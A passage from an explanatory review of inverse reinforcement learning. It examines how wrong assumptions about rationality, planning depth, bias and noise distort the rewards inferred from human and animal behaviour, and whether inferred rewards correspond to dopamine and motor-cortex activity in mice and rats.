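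Potential shaping causes the distortion. Suppose a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 can go home directly or through a side room, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.89. The analyst can take any reward function that fits the mouse's choices, add 890 for entering the side room and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.89 these changes cancel (890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0), so the new reward function fits just as well. At the mouse's real discount factor they leave 890 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −10, which could easily reverse the ranking of the two routes.

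An error in the assumed transition probabilities causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where a move to the right has an equal chance of ending straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down. The agent could get a reward of 1 wherever it ends up, or −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same way in either case. But if the analyst believes that the floor isn't slippery, only the reward for going straight counts, and the two reward functions imply opposite preferences.

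These are worst cases, because in Skalse and Abate's definition a single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to make a model fail, however well it does with all the others. They note that restricting the possible rewards may remove such pairs, provided the true reward function satisfies the restriction. For the animal with two delayed rewards, there are only two numbers to infer, and changing the assumed discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 changes their inferred ratio only from 1.37 to 1.42. A very small error in the discount factor is therefore a serious problem for a model with a free reward for every action, but probably not for one with a few well-chosen features. A large error, such as assuming 0.9 instead of 0.5, is serious for both.

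Skalse and Abate also studied small changes in the policy, caused by either a slightly wrong behavioural model or limited observations. They proved that a behavioural model cannot guarantee an accurate result if its choices change smoothly with the reward, as they do in both softmax models, because an arbitrarily small change in the policy can correspond to a completely reversed ranking.

The proof relies on animals that have almost no preference between their options. If the left spout is worth 0.002 more than the right one, a mouse with a temperature of 1 will choose it 50.05 per cent of the time. If it is worth 0.002 less, the mouse will choose it 49.95 per cent of the time. These policies are almost identical even though the preferences are opposite, and an analyst would need about four million choices to distinguish either from indifference with reasonable confidence. Requiring larger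 rewards doesn't help, because rewards of 10.002 and 10 differ by the same amount. But as Skalse and Abate later acknowledged, real agents probably seldom have preferences this weak. The result is much less worrying for a mouse that chooses one spout 80 per cent of the time.

### Simulated biases

The theory describes what could go wrong, but not how much typically does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this by simulating people with known rewards and known biases. They argue that real people wouldn't do for this purpose, because nobody has independent knowledge of a person's true reward function. They produced each bias by changing one part of the calculation of values:

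| Simulated bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Softmax noise | Averages over the actions, giving better ones more weight, instead of taking the best |
| Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest result of an action as more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the chance of good or bad results |
| Loss aversion | Compresses large rewards and weights losses differently from gains |
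| Attention to peaks | Counts the best moment of an experience more than the total |
| Impatience | Lowers the discount factor |
| Short horizon | Plans only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts short delays steeply and long delays gently |

The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision processes with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues recorded up to 30 steps of behaviour, calculated the exact posterior probability of each reward function, and checked how much probability the true one received.

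When the analyst knew the bias, behaviour shaped by any type of bias except loss aversion could reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. Moderate optimism was the most informative. The illusion of control came second, but at a setting where the simulated person treated all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative setting. Many other settings made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

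A bias helps an analyst infer the reward when it makes behaviour depend more on that reward. In one small grid, a rational agent always took a long way round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent went to the nearer reward only when it was worth 1, so an analyst who knew about the short-sightedness could tell the two cases apart. Softmax noise helps in a different way, by letting the analyst use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how much actions differ in value.

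Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The simulated drivers planned three, five or seven steps ahead, and the analyst knew which:

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Inferring the reward function from the behaviour of the most far-sighted drivers was little better than guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time. These drivers merged between two other cars whatever their reward function was. The short-sighted drivers also merged in most cases, but those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

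The results were much worse when the analyst wrongly assumed softmax choice, and this error mattered far more than any difference between the biases. In some cases the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior probabilities.

An analyst who assumes the wrong model of rationality misinterprets every choice in the same way, so more data can make them more confident in the wrong reward. Suppose an analyst starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a mouse: that it values a distant reward much more than a nearby one, or that it values them about equally. The first is true, but the mouse is short-sighted in its planning and keeps going to the nearby reward. If each of these choices has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, according to the analyst's softmax model, then ten choices reduce the probability of the first hypothesis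 from one half to about 1 in 10,000.

Chan and colleagues always set the assumed temperature to 0.1, which treats the agent as fairly consistent. An analyst who estimated the temperature from the data might conclude that the agent was very erratic, and so be less confident in the wrong reward. Their comparison may therefore exaggerate the harm caused by a wrong assumption about rationality.

Their most useful finding for research on real behaviour is that a rough model of the bias often helps. In many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred the reward much more accurately than one who assumed softmax choice. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon, was better than ignoring short-sightedness. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have a mixture, and researchers don't know in advance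 which to include.

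## Can rationality assumptions be relaxed or learned from the data?

Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, but when she gets close to a doughnut shop on the way, she goes in and eats there. She knows that the same chain has another branch nearer to her starting point. A model with softmax choice and a fixed discount factor can explain her path only by treating part of it as noise. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking.

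*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) explains paths like Alice's by building specific human limitations into the behavioural model. Other researchers have tried to learn the limitations from data instead.

### Temptation and false beliefs

In Evans and colleagues' model, a reward U that is d steps away is worth U/(1 + kd) now, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut gives a reward of 4 and a meal at the café gives 7.5. Alice starts four steps from the nearer doughnut shop, five from the second and seven from the café. At the start, a doughnut from the nearer shop is worth 4/5 = 0.80 and the meal 7.5/8 = 0.94, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the second shop and three from the café, a doughnut is worth 4/2 = 2 and the meal 7.5/4 = 1.88, so she gets a doughnut instead.

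If Alice's choices contain no noise, her path implies that the café is worth between 6.4 and 8. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. The analyst can therefore infer that she prefers the café even though she ate a doughnut.

In the model, Alice is a naive planner because she assumes she will see things tomorrow as she does today. Beth has the same preferences but is a sophisticated planner. She knows she would give in, so she takes an eight-step route to the café that avoids both shops. At the start, the café by this route is worth 7.5/9 = 0.83, still more than the nearer doughnut. Her detour narrows the estimate of the café's undiscounted worth to between 7.2 and 8.

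The model also covers mistaken beliefs. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop on the same route, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café. Evans and colleagues therefore infer the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of planning and level of noise together. They start by treating all values within a range as equally likely for each quantity, then calculate how well every combination explains the path. The result shows how the quantities depend on one another. If Beth probably thought the noodle shop was open, her path suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her path isn't evidence about whether she likes them.

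Evans and colleagues tested the model by comparing its inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, then a path like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people explained a path in their own words without seeing any earlier trips. The three leading explanations for each path were the same for the model and the participants, and in both cases false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. Temptation scored lower in the model because it requires the rewards to fall in a narrow range, as in the example.

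The third experiment showed 50 people three trips by one walker, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought the walker did. This is weaker support for the model than it looks. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 27 people out of 50 a 95 per cent interval extends about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the model's is a degree of confidence and the participants' is a proportion of people. If every participant had been 59 per cent sure of the café, all of them would have chosen it. The more informative result is that about half the participants did not simply pick the food the walker had chosen most often.

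These experiments show that the model's inferences about a person's motives roughly match those people make. They don't show that either set of inferences is correct, since the walkers were invented and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Planning depth that varies with the situation

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied the same general strategy to people playing fast-moving games. They assumed that people plan only a limited distance ahead and that this distance changes with the situation. Earlier laboratory studies had found, for example, that people plan less far ahead under time pressure.

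Their method fits a separate model to each person. It contains one reward function and four planners, each with a different depth h. All four planners learn from the same reward, and a rule p(h|s) weights them according to the situation:

π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) πʰ(a|s), summing over the depths h

If a shallow planner would wait at the kerb 40 per cent of the time and a deep planner 20 per cent, weighting them 0.75 and 0.25 gives a 35 per cent chance of waiting.

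Fitting takes two stages. The first learns the reward function and the four planners, using a form of adversarial IRL in which the imitating policy is an equal mixture of the planners. The second keeps these fixed and adjusts only the weighting rule, to make the person's recorded moves as probable as possible.

In the pedestrian game, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. They could wait or move in four directions, and they earned points for moving forward and finishing early. A collision ended the round and lost the player 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the colour of the car. The planners planned 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead.

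The highway data came from a 2024 study by Sang Ho Lee and colleagues. Their 47 participants drove along a three-lane road among 35 other cars, and could speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing every 0.2 seconds. They earned points at a rate that rose with the square of their speed. A collision deducted only as many points as a driver earned in 1.4 seconds at top speed, but it also ended the round, and 72 per cent of rounds ended that way. Lee and colleagues had already analysed the data with adversarial IRL, and found that self-reported impulsivity was more closely related to performance in the game than to traditional laboratory measures of impulsivity. For this task, Kim and colleagues used depths of 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

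Kim and colleagues tested the models on maps and traffic scenarios that they had left out of the fitting. Compared with standard adversarial IRL, their method raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 0.549 to 0.647 for pedestrians and from 0.629 to 0.718 for drivers. The table also shows the typical probability that each model gave to the person's actual move, calculated from the average log-likelihood:

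| Model | Pedestrians: correct | Pedestrians: typical probability | Drivers: correct | Drivers: typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | Under 0.001% | 62.9% | 1% |
| One planner of fixed depth | 61.0% | 12% | 65.4% | 7% |
| Four planners, weights fixed within a round | 61.7% | 19% | 67.5% | 18% |
| Four planners, weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 21% | 71.8% | 22% |
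| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 39% | 79.4% | 54% |

### Is the depth real?

Plain imitation predicted the held-out moves best in both games, so the new model outperformed only the other models that learn a reward. In the highway game, drivers did nothing on 79.4 per cent of steps, and always predicting "nothing" would have been right more often than the new model. The new model typically assigned the move a person made a probability barely above 20 per cent, the result of guessing evenly among five moves. The standard model scored far worse than guessing because it sometimes assigned almost no probability to the move the person made.

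Besides testing how well the fitted models predicted single moves, Kim and colleagues had them play the games. People got across the roads in 52 per cent of the held-out rounds. Simulated pedestrians from the new model succeeded 8 percentage points more often, those from standard adversarial IRL 27 points more often, and those from imitation 14 points less often. A simple rule based on the time until a collision gave a higher typical probability to people's moves than the new model did, yet its pedestrians almost never got across. A model with a reward can capture some of the purpose in people's behaviour that a summary of single moves misses.

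The improvement over standard adversarial IRL could still come from flexibility rather than depth. In the highway game, the new model has 4.1 times as many parameters. The version with weights fixed within a round has the same number, so the comparison is fairer, but it uses whatever weights the rule gives at the first moment of the round. Kim and colleagues also tried weights that never change. In one highway training run, standard adversarial IRL got 62.4 per cent of moves right, an equal mixture of the four planners 68.8 per cent, the best fixed weights 69.4 per cent, and weights that varied with the situation 72.0 per cent. Mixing the planners equally therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain.

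Mixing planners can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to foresight. If one planner gives almost no probability to a move that was played, another may give it 20 per cent, and the average avoids a very poor score. None of the baselines mixed four planners of the same depth, trained from different random starting points, with weights that varied by situation. Such a model would be just as flexible as the new one, so comparing the two would show whether the differences in depth matter.

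In this model, a planner with a depth of 2 adds up the rewards it receives over two steps and uses a learned estimate of value for later rewards, rather than ignoring them. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were exact, the expected learning signal would be the same at every depth. The planners differ because their estimates are imperfect and depth determines how much each planner relies on its estimates.

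The standard model could fit any softmax choices if its reward function were flexible enough, so its poor performance must come partly from the small network that represents the reward, or from the training. The poor performance therefore also does not show that people plan less far ahead than the model assumes.

The change in assumptions made little difference to the inferred rewards. Rewards from the new method and the standard one had an average correlation of 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two training runs of the new method correlated only slightly better with each other, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have identified people's true rewards. They gave the planners some of the reward directly during training, including a penalty for collisions, so the model did not have to infer those parts from behaviour.

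### Anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects something real about a person, it might be related to traits measured outside the game. Kim and colleagues tested two measures. The first, depth variability, is the mutual information between situation and depth:

I(s;h) = H(average weights) − average of H(weights in each state)

Here H is entropy. Someone who gave two depths equal weight in every situation would score 0. Someone who used one depth in half of all situations and the other depth in the rest would score ln 2, or 0.69. The second measure, depth shift, is the average depth near a vehicle minus the average depth in safer situations. The table gives rank correlations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The intervals for drivers are approximations based on the sample size:

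| Comparison | Correlation | After allowing for game score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians: anxiety and depth variability | −0.295 (−0.53 to −0.02), p = 0.033 | −0.225 (−0.48 to 0.05), p = 0.108 |
| Pedestrians: motor impulsivity and depth shift | −0.175 (−0.39 to 0.06), p = 0.214 | −0.245 (−0.46 to 0.01), p = 0.080 |
| Drivers: motor impulsivity and depth shift | 0.290 (about 0 to 0.53), p = 0.048 | 0.423 (about 0.15 to 0.63), p = 0.003 |

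The link with anxiety is fragile. It depends on how long the researchers trained the weighting rule, and they chose 500 steps partly because the depth measures agreed best between training runs at that point. When they stopped training where a separate validation set favoured, the model predicted held-out moves better, but the correlation shrank to −0.08 (p = 0.57). When they simulated players whose weights never changed with the situation, the correlation with anxiety was still −0.24, so the link could reflect which depths a person uses on average rather than how much the depth varies.

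The result for impulsive drivers is stronger. Pedestrians' inferred depth fell near a car while drivers' rose, and in both games these shifts tended to be larger in more impulsive people. Impulsive drivers therefore appeared to look further ahead near another car, which is surprising for impulsive people. The measure is also unstable. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model on the same data, drivers' depth shifts correlated at only about 0.2 between runs. Averaging three runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

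Changes in noise could also look like changes in depth. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a softmax model in which noise depends on the state, so a person might choose carefully in one place and erratically in another. In the pedestrian game, the two shallower planners moved back or sideways about 5 per cent of the time near a car, and the two deeper ones about 20 per cent. A shallow planner who pressed a random key on one step in five would move back or sideways about 16 per cent of the time. Random presses would also reduce forward moves, which hardly change with depth, so the two explanations predict somewhat different behaviour. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that noise that changes only near vehicles can shift the inferred depth even if the real depth stays the same.

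### Learning the bias

To build a limitation into the model, the analyst must know which one matters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this requirement by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network receives a map and a reward function and predicts what the person would do. Once the network is trained, the analyst can adjust the reward function until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.

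Armstrong and Mindermann's argument rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the person could still be working against their own wishes in every task, so the researchers tried two further kinds of information.

The first was a set of tasks in which the analyst already knows the reward. Suppose that in one maze a nearby prize is worth 1 and a distant prize is worth 4, and a person keeps stopping at the nearby one. The analyst learns that this person is short-sighted. If the same person later stops at a nearby blue square and ignores a distant red one, the analyst won't conclude that blue must be worth more.

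The second assumption was that people are close to rational. Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted this learned planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. Starting from a rational planner makes the fit less likely to imply that people act against their own goals.

They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent in small mazes, with 8,000 mazes for each test. The method with known rewards used 7,000 of the mazes to learn the planner and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. The table shows how much of the best possible reward someone would earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The first three columns use the same kind of neural network, and the last uses an exact calculation that assumes rational planning:

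| Simulated agent | Assumes perfect choice | Assumes softmax choice | Learns the planner from known rewards | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Naive about temptation | 86% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 88% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Noisy and naive | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

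The method that assumed near-rationality averaged about 85 per cent, so learning the planner helped on average. But for agents without noise, the exact planner usually did better, even when it ignored their bias. The neural network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases. For noisy agents, exact planning with the wrong model of noise recovered almost nothing.

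Shah and colleagues also found that a method can predict behaviour well while inferring a useless reward. When they removed the rational starting point, one version of their method predicted 72 per cent of a rational agent's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with about 63 per cent for the versions that kept it. But planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with at least 86 per cent for the versions that kept the rational starting point. With the exact planner, the inferred rewards were excellent, but the method predicted only 26 per cent of moves, partly because several moves were often equally good. A learned planner can compensate for a wrong reward even after the maze changes, so predicting behaviour in a new maze is a much weaker test of the reward when the analyst has also learned the planner.

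### Consistent habits

People's departures from the best choice are often consistent. Suppose someone can walk to work by a short route or a slightly longer one, and the analyst assumes their only goal is a short walk. A softmax model might give the short route a probability of 73 per cent each day. If the person takes the longer route four days running, the model still gives the short route a probability of 73 per cent on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

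Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the softmax to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the total reward expected from policy π

Here β is the inverse temperature. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person keeps a single policy. In a simplified version, a person has one of two habits, taking either the short route or the longer route on 90 per cent of days. The short-route habit has a prior probability of 73 per cent. After four days on the longer route, the long-route habit is almost certain, and the model gives the longer route a 90 per cent probability on the fifth day.

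Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. In three kitchens, the usual softmax model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on many other people's games, although it adapted to each player during a single game of less than three minutes.

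However, the researchers gave the model the game's reward and assumed that the players were close to rational. They argue that a model that predicts better when the reward is known should also infer unknown rewards better, but they leave testing this to future work. The example of the walker shows why this may not hold. The walker may take the longer route every day out of habit or because it goes through a park. If the analyst has fixed the reward as a short walk, the model will attribute the longer route to habit, even if the walker chose it for the park. If the reward is unknown, the walker's choices fit both explanations.

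Simpler decisions may require weaker assumptions about rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-off choices between two options, where a person's preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who starts to treat patients once the chance of disease reaches 20 per cent seems to consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Only uncertain cases reveal this threshold. The paper proves that uncertain decisions can identify the exact trade-off even when the person doesn't decide optimally. The result does not cover sequences of choices, such as a path through a maze.

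### What the analyst still has to assume

An analyst who builds a limitation into a model has to choose its form and take the rest of the model as given. In Evans and colleagues' model, the analyst assumes the hyperbolic curve, the list of places the walker might want to go and the prior probability of heavy noise. If the analyst assigns heavy noise a lower prior probability, the probability that the walker preferred the café rises above 0.59.

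Kim and colleagues assume that one reward function serves every depth, and they specify the set of depths and the end-of-round rewards themselves. To test part of this, they suggest putting the same person under time pressure, which should reduce the inferred depth. If it also changed the inferred reward, the model would not have separated what people want from how far ahead they look.

To learn the bias, an analyst must either have tasks with known rewards or assume that people are nearly rational. The analyst must also assume that a planner learned from one task applies to others. For a mouse, the closest thing to a known reward is probably water when it is thirsty. A planner learned from thirsty mice would help interpret other behaviour only if mice plan the same way when they explore or look for shelter. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that planning is the same across tasks a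 strong one even for people, who may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

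## Do inferred rewards match activity in the brain?

An analyst who has inferred a reward function from an animal's behaviour can look for signs of it in the animal's brain. Dopamine is an obvious place to start, because neurons release it in bursts that often track reward prediction errors in laboratory tasks. Even if dopamine were highest during the actions with the highest inferred rewards, the analyst might not have found what the animal wants, because many reward functions are compatible with the same behaviour. One of them depends only on how often the animal takes each action, and a brain signal could match it without having anything to do with the animal's wants.

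### Prediction errors and action frequencies

This problem follows from the formula for compatible rewards in the causal-entropy model. For the animal's real reward, f is the value function V, so rearranging the formula at temperature λ gives

λ ln π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s), summing over the possible next states s′

In this model, the average reward prediction error for action a, calculated with soft values (the right-hand side), equals a quantity that depends only on how often the animal takes that action (the left-hand side). That quantity is also a compatible reward function, the trivial one with f = 0.

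Suppose that after sniffing, a mouse grooms 70 per cent of the time, runs 20 per cent and rears up 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the expected prediction errors for these movements are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, whatever the mouse's real rewards are. They average −0.80 because the soft value of a state includes a bonus for varied choices, whereas ordinary prediction errors average zero after learning. If a neuron's activity followed the three errors, it could reflect a prediction error, a reward or how habitual each movement is.

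A brain signal can match one reward that is compatible with the behaviour and not another. For the animal that lives in A and B, a signal that followed action frequency would match the trivial reward perfectly and the reward with f(B) = 2 hardly at all. A signal that followed the animal's real reward might not match the one an analyst inferred, so the lack of a match is also weak evidence that the signal does not follow the real reward.

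A researcher could try to remove the effect of action frequency statistically and check whether the inferred reward still predicts the brain signal. This check is sensible for a reward built from a few features. But if the model has a free reward for every action in every state, all that remains is the part that depends on f, which the behaviour does not determine. Any remaining match would then depend on which of the rewards compatible with the behaviour the algorithm happened to choose.

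### Dopamine in freely exploring mice

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in mice that had no task. The mice explored an empty round arena in the dark for 30 minutes at a time. Software divided their movements into 37 common "syllables", such as a turn or a rear, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. A fluorescent sensor recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep part of the brain that helps organise movement.

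Dopamine rose briefly during nearly every syllable. The average rise was almost as large as when a mouse found a piece of chocolate (2.12 against 2.36 in standardised units), although the researchers recorded only ten chocolate responses. The size of a rise gave little information about which syllable the mouse was performing. But after an unusually large rise, the mouse used the same syllable more often over the next few minutes and chose syllables less predictably over the next few seconds.

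Syllables accompanied by more dopamine on average were also more common. A relationship like this could make an inferred reward match dopamine, so it matters whether dopamine makes a syllable common or merely accompanies common syllables.

Markowitz and colleagues tested this by using light to release dopamine whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. They set the light to raise dopamine about as much as it rises naturally, and targeted six syllables in turn in each mouse. The mice used the targeted syllables more than control mice did, and the increase lasted into later sessions without stimulation. The light did not trigger the syllable or change how the mouse was moving at that moment. These results are strong evidence that dopamine can make a movement more common.

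Only some of the mice learned in this way. Those whose behaviour followed their natural dopamine most closely also tended to respond most to the stimulation (a correlation of 0.51), which suggests that natural and artificial rises in dopamine work alike. The review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* interprets the experiment as support for the view that dopamine acts as a moment-to-moment teaching signal. It adds that natural levels of dopamine may have immediate effects that current measures of behaviour are too crude to detect.

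Markowitz and colleagues found that stimulation reinforced the targeted syllable without affecting others, but the effect may be less precise at first. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, stimulation initially also reinforced similar movements and movements made a few seconds earlier, and the mice only gradually narrowed their behaviour to the targeted movement. If natural dopamine works this way, a movement could become common because of dopamine that arrived after it. Comparing each movement's inferred reward with the dopamine at that moment would then miss part of the relationship.

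### Is dopamine the reward or the prediction error?

The stimulation experiment does not show whether dopamine corresponds to r or to δ, the prediction error. Suppose each pulse of light adds an amount c to the prediction error:

δ + c = r + γV(s′) − V(s) + c = (r + c) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The mouse would learn exactly as if the reward itself had risen by c. Markowitz and colleagues also built a simulated learner that chose each syllable to maximise future dopamine, and it learned to move between syllables much as the mice did. Their main version treated dopamine as a reward, but they note that some versions treating it as a prediction error also fit the data.

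If dopamine represents reward, it is reasonable to compare it with an inferred reward. But if it represents a prediction error, the causal-entropy model predicts that its average for each action is λ ln π(a|s). The analyst can calculate that by counting how often the mouse makes each movement, without inferring a reward.

Markowitz and colleagues also discuss other explanations, including an action prediction error, which compares what the animal does with what it usually does in that situation. If this signal grew as actions became less expected, it would be highest for rare actions, whereas the trivial reward, λ ln π(a|s), is highest for common ones. A positive correlation between dopamine and the trivial reward would therefore count against this simple form of the explanation, but it would not distinguish reward from habit.

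### Recovering dopamine from behaviour

Wu and colleagues tried to recover these dopamine signals from behaviour alone. They used 159 movement sequences from the same dataset, with ten types of movement as states. A simulated learner that treated dopamine as its reward had reproduced the mice's behaviour, so Wu and colleagues expected the reward inferred from behaviour to resemble dopamine.

Wu and colleagues inferred a distribution of rewards for each change of movement, to allow for the variation in dopamine between trials. Their method uses first-order stochastic dominance to compare the distribution of total reward the mouse would collect with the distribution a model's policy would collect. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, a value drawn from the first is no more likely to fall below the threshold than a value drawn from the second. The method searches for rewards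 that bring the mouse's distribution as close as possible to dominating the policy's.

The average inferred rewards correlated at about 0.3 with average dopamine, so they account for about 9 per cent of its variation. A model with fixed rewards also gave a moderate correlation, and one with skewed, or lopsided, reward distributions gave the highest. The skewed distributions were also closer to the recorded dopamine distributions than those from Bayesian IRL were. The researchers measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

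Action frequency could explain much of the correlation. With ten states and ten actions, there are 100 average rewards to infer from a policy with at most 90 independent action probabilities. Markowitz and colleagues had already found that dopamine tends to be higher for common syllables. Wu and colleagues compare several reward models, but they do not report how well the logarithm of each action's frequency predicts dopamine. If it also gave a correlation of about 0.3, the inferred average rewards would predict dopamine no better than action frequency does.

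The identity between prediction errors and action frequencies does not hold exactly for the new method, because the method assumes that the mouse dislikes risk. By default, the model scores an option by the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Suppose one movement has a bell-shaped reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The average of its worst 5 per cent is 1 − 2.06 = −1.06, so the model gives it the same probability as a movement with a guaranteed reward of −1.06. A single choice between movements therefore can't show how variable the rewards are. To estimate that variability, the method has to rely on its assumptions about risk, its prior and patterns across longer sequences.

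The match in shape is also less independent of dopamine than it looks, because Wu and colleagues chose skewed distributions after earlier research found that dopamine-related signals in rodents are skewed. They describe that skew as leaning left, but later describe the recorded dopamine distributions as often leaning right and having several peaks. This inconsistency doesn't invalidate the fit, since their skewed family can lean either way, but it makes it unclear which property of dopamine they meant to capture. The family also has only one peak. They gave Bayesian IRL the same choice of skewed or symmetric rewards, so skew alone probably doesn't explain why their method came closer.

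Comparing whole distributions also requires a common scale, which can't be obtained from behaviour alone. Markowitz and colleagues standardised their dopamine traces, and Wu and colleagues' usual prior for rewards has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The traces and the rewards could therefore have had a similar spread before the method was fitted to data from the mice.

Wu and colleagues say their method finds a compatible reward distribution, not the one true reward. But they also conclude that detailed features of dopamine, such as its variability, can be decoded from behaviour alone. The evidence for this is weak without a comparison between their method and simple action frequencies.

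### From motor cortex to reward

*NeuRL* uses inferred rewards as an intermediate step between brain activity and behaviour. In its lever task, rats had to hold on for 1.6 seconds before a vibration came. The researchers divided each trial into steps of 0.2 seconds, and at each step the rat could keep holding or let go. They then used inverse action-value iteration to infer a reward for each action at each step. These rewards reproduced the rats' pattern of releases exactly, which is always possible when every action at every step can have its own reward.

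The next step was to predict the rewards from the activity of 30 neurons in one rat and 33 in another. The neurons were in the rostral forelimb area, a part of the motor cortex that helps to plan movements. For new trials, the method turned neural activity into predicted rewards, calculated the values and predicted when the rat would let go. The table shows how often each method chose exactly the right step:

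| Method | Rat 1 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural activity to reward to action | 36% | 44% |
| Neural activity directly to action, neural network | 21% | 34% |
| Neural activity directly to action, logistic regression | 15% | 33% |
| Random guessing | 4% | 12% |

Using the reward as an intermediate step improved the predictions, perhaps because calculating values connects each step with the later ones. But the inferred rewards come from the logarithms of the rats' action probabilities, so neural activity that helps prepare a release would predict them even if it had nothing to do with reward. The methods also used the time since the start of the trial, which helps predict the release because a trained rat usually lets go soon after the vibration. Comparing them with a model that used only the time would show how much the neural activity contributed.

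The researchers had identified ten neurons that connect the rostral forelimb area to the area that carries out forelimb movements. They then simulated an intervention by setting the activity of some of these neurons to zero in the model after the vibration, and the simulated rats let go of the lever later. In four other rats, they used light to inhibit the same type of neuron on a quarter of trials. These rats also reacted more slowly when the inhibition came in the response period, but not when it came earlier, while they were holding the lever. The model reproduced both results, but the direct methods did not.

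One of those two agreements is uninformative. In the model, a rat's choices after the vibration depend only on rewards from that point on, so changing earlier rewards could not have affected its reaction time. The slower reactions are better evidence, but to simulate inhibition, the researchers modelled the rewards as a weighted sum of each neuron's average activity. With at least 30 neurons and only about a dozen time steps, many different sets of weights would have fitted the rewards equally well, and these could give different predictions for silencing a particular neuron.

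The comparison with the direct methods was also uneven, because those methods learned from single trials while *NeuRL* used averages over all trials. The real inhibition shows that these neurons affect when a rat lets go, but not that they do so by representing a reward.

### Looking for mistaken beliefs

Animals may also act on false beliefs, and standard IRL can wrongly attribute the resulting behaviour to preferences. Inverse rational control infers the reward function and the animal's beliefs about its surroundings together. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the idea to foraging, and *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extended it to tasks with continuous movement. Both assume the animal acts rationally given its beliefs, even if they are wrong.

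In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Cashin-Garbutt (2021) interviewed Xaq Pitkow, a neuroscientist who helped develop the method. Pitkow's team creates artificial agents, each of which behaves optimally for a different imagined world. They give every agent the animal's task, find the one that behaves most like the animal, and attribute that agent's rewards and assumptions to the animal. They can also calculate what the agent would believe at each moment, which gives them something specific to look for in the brain.

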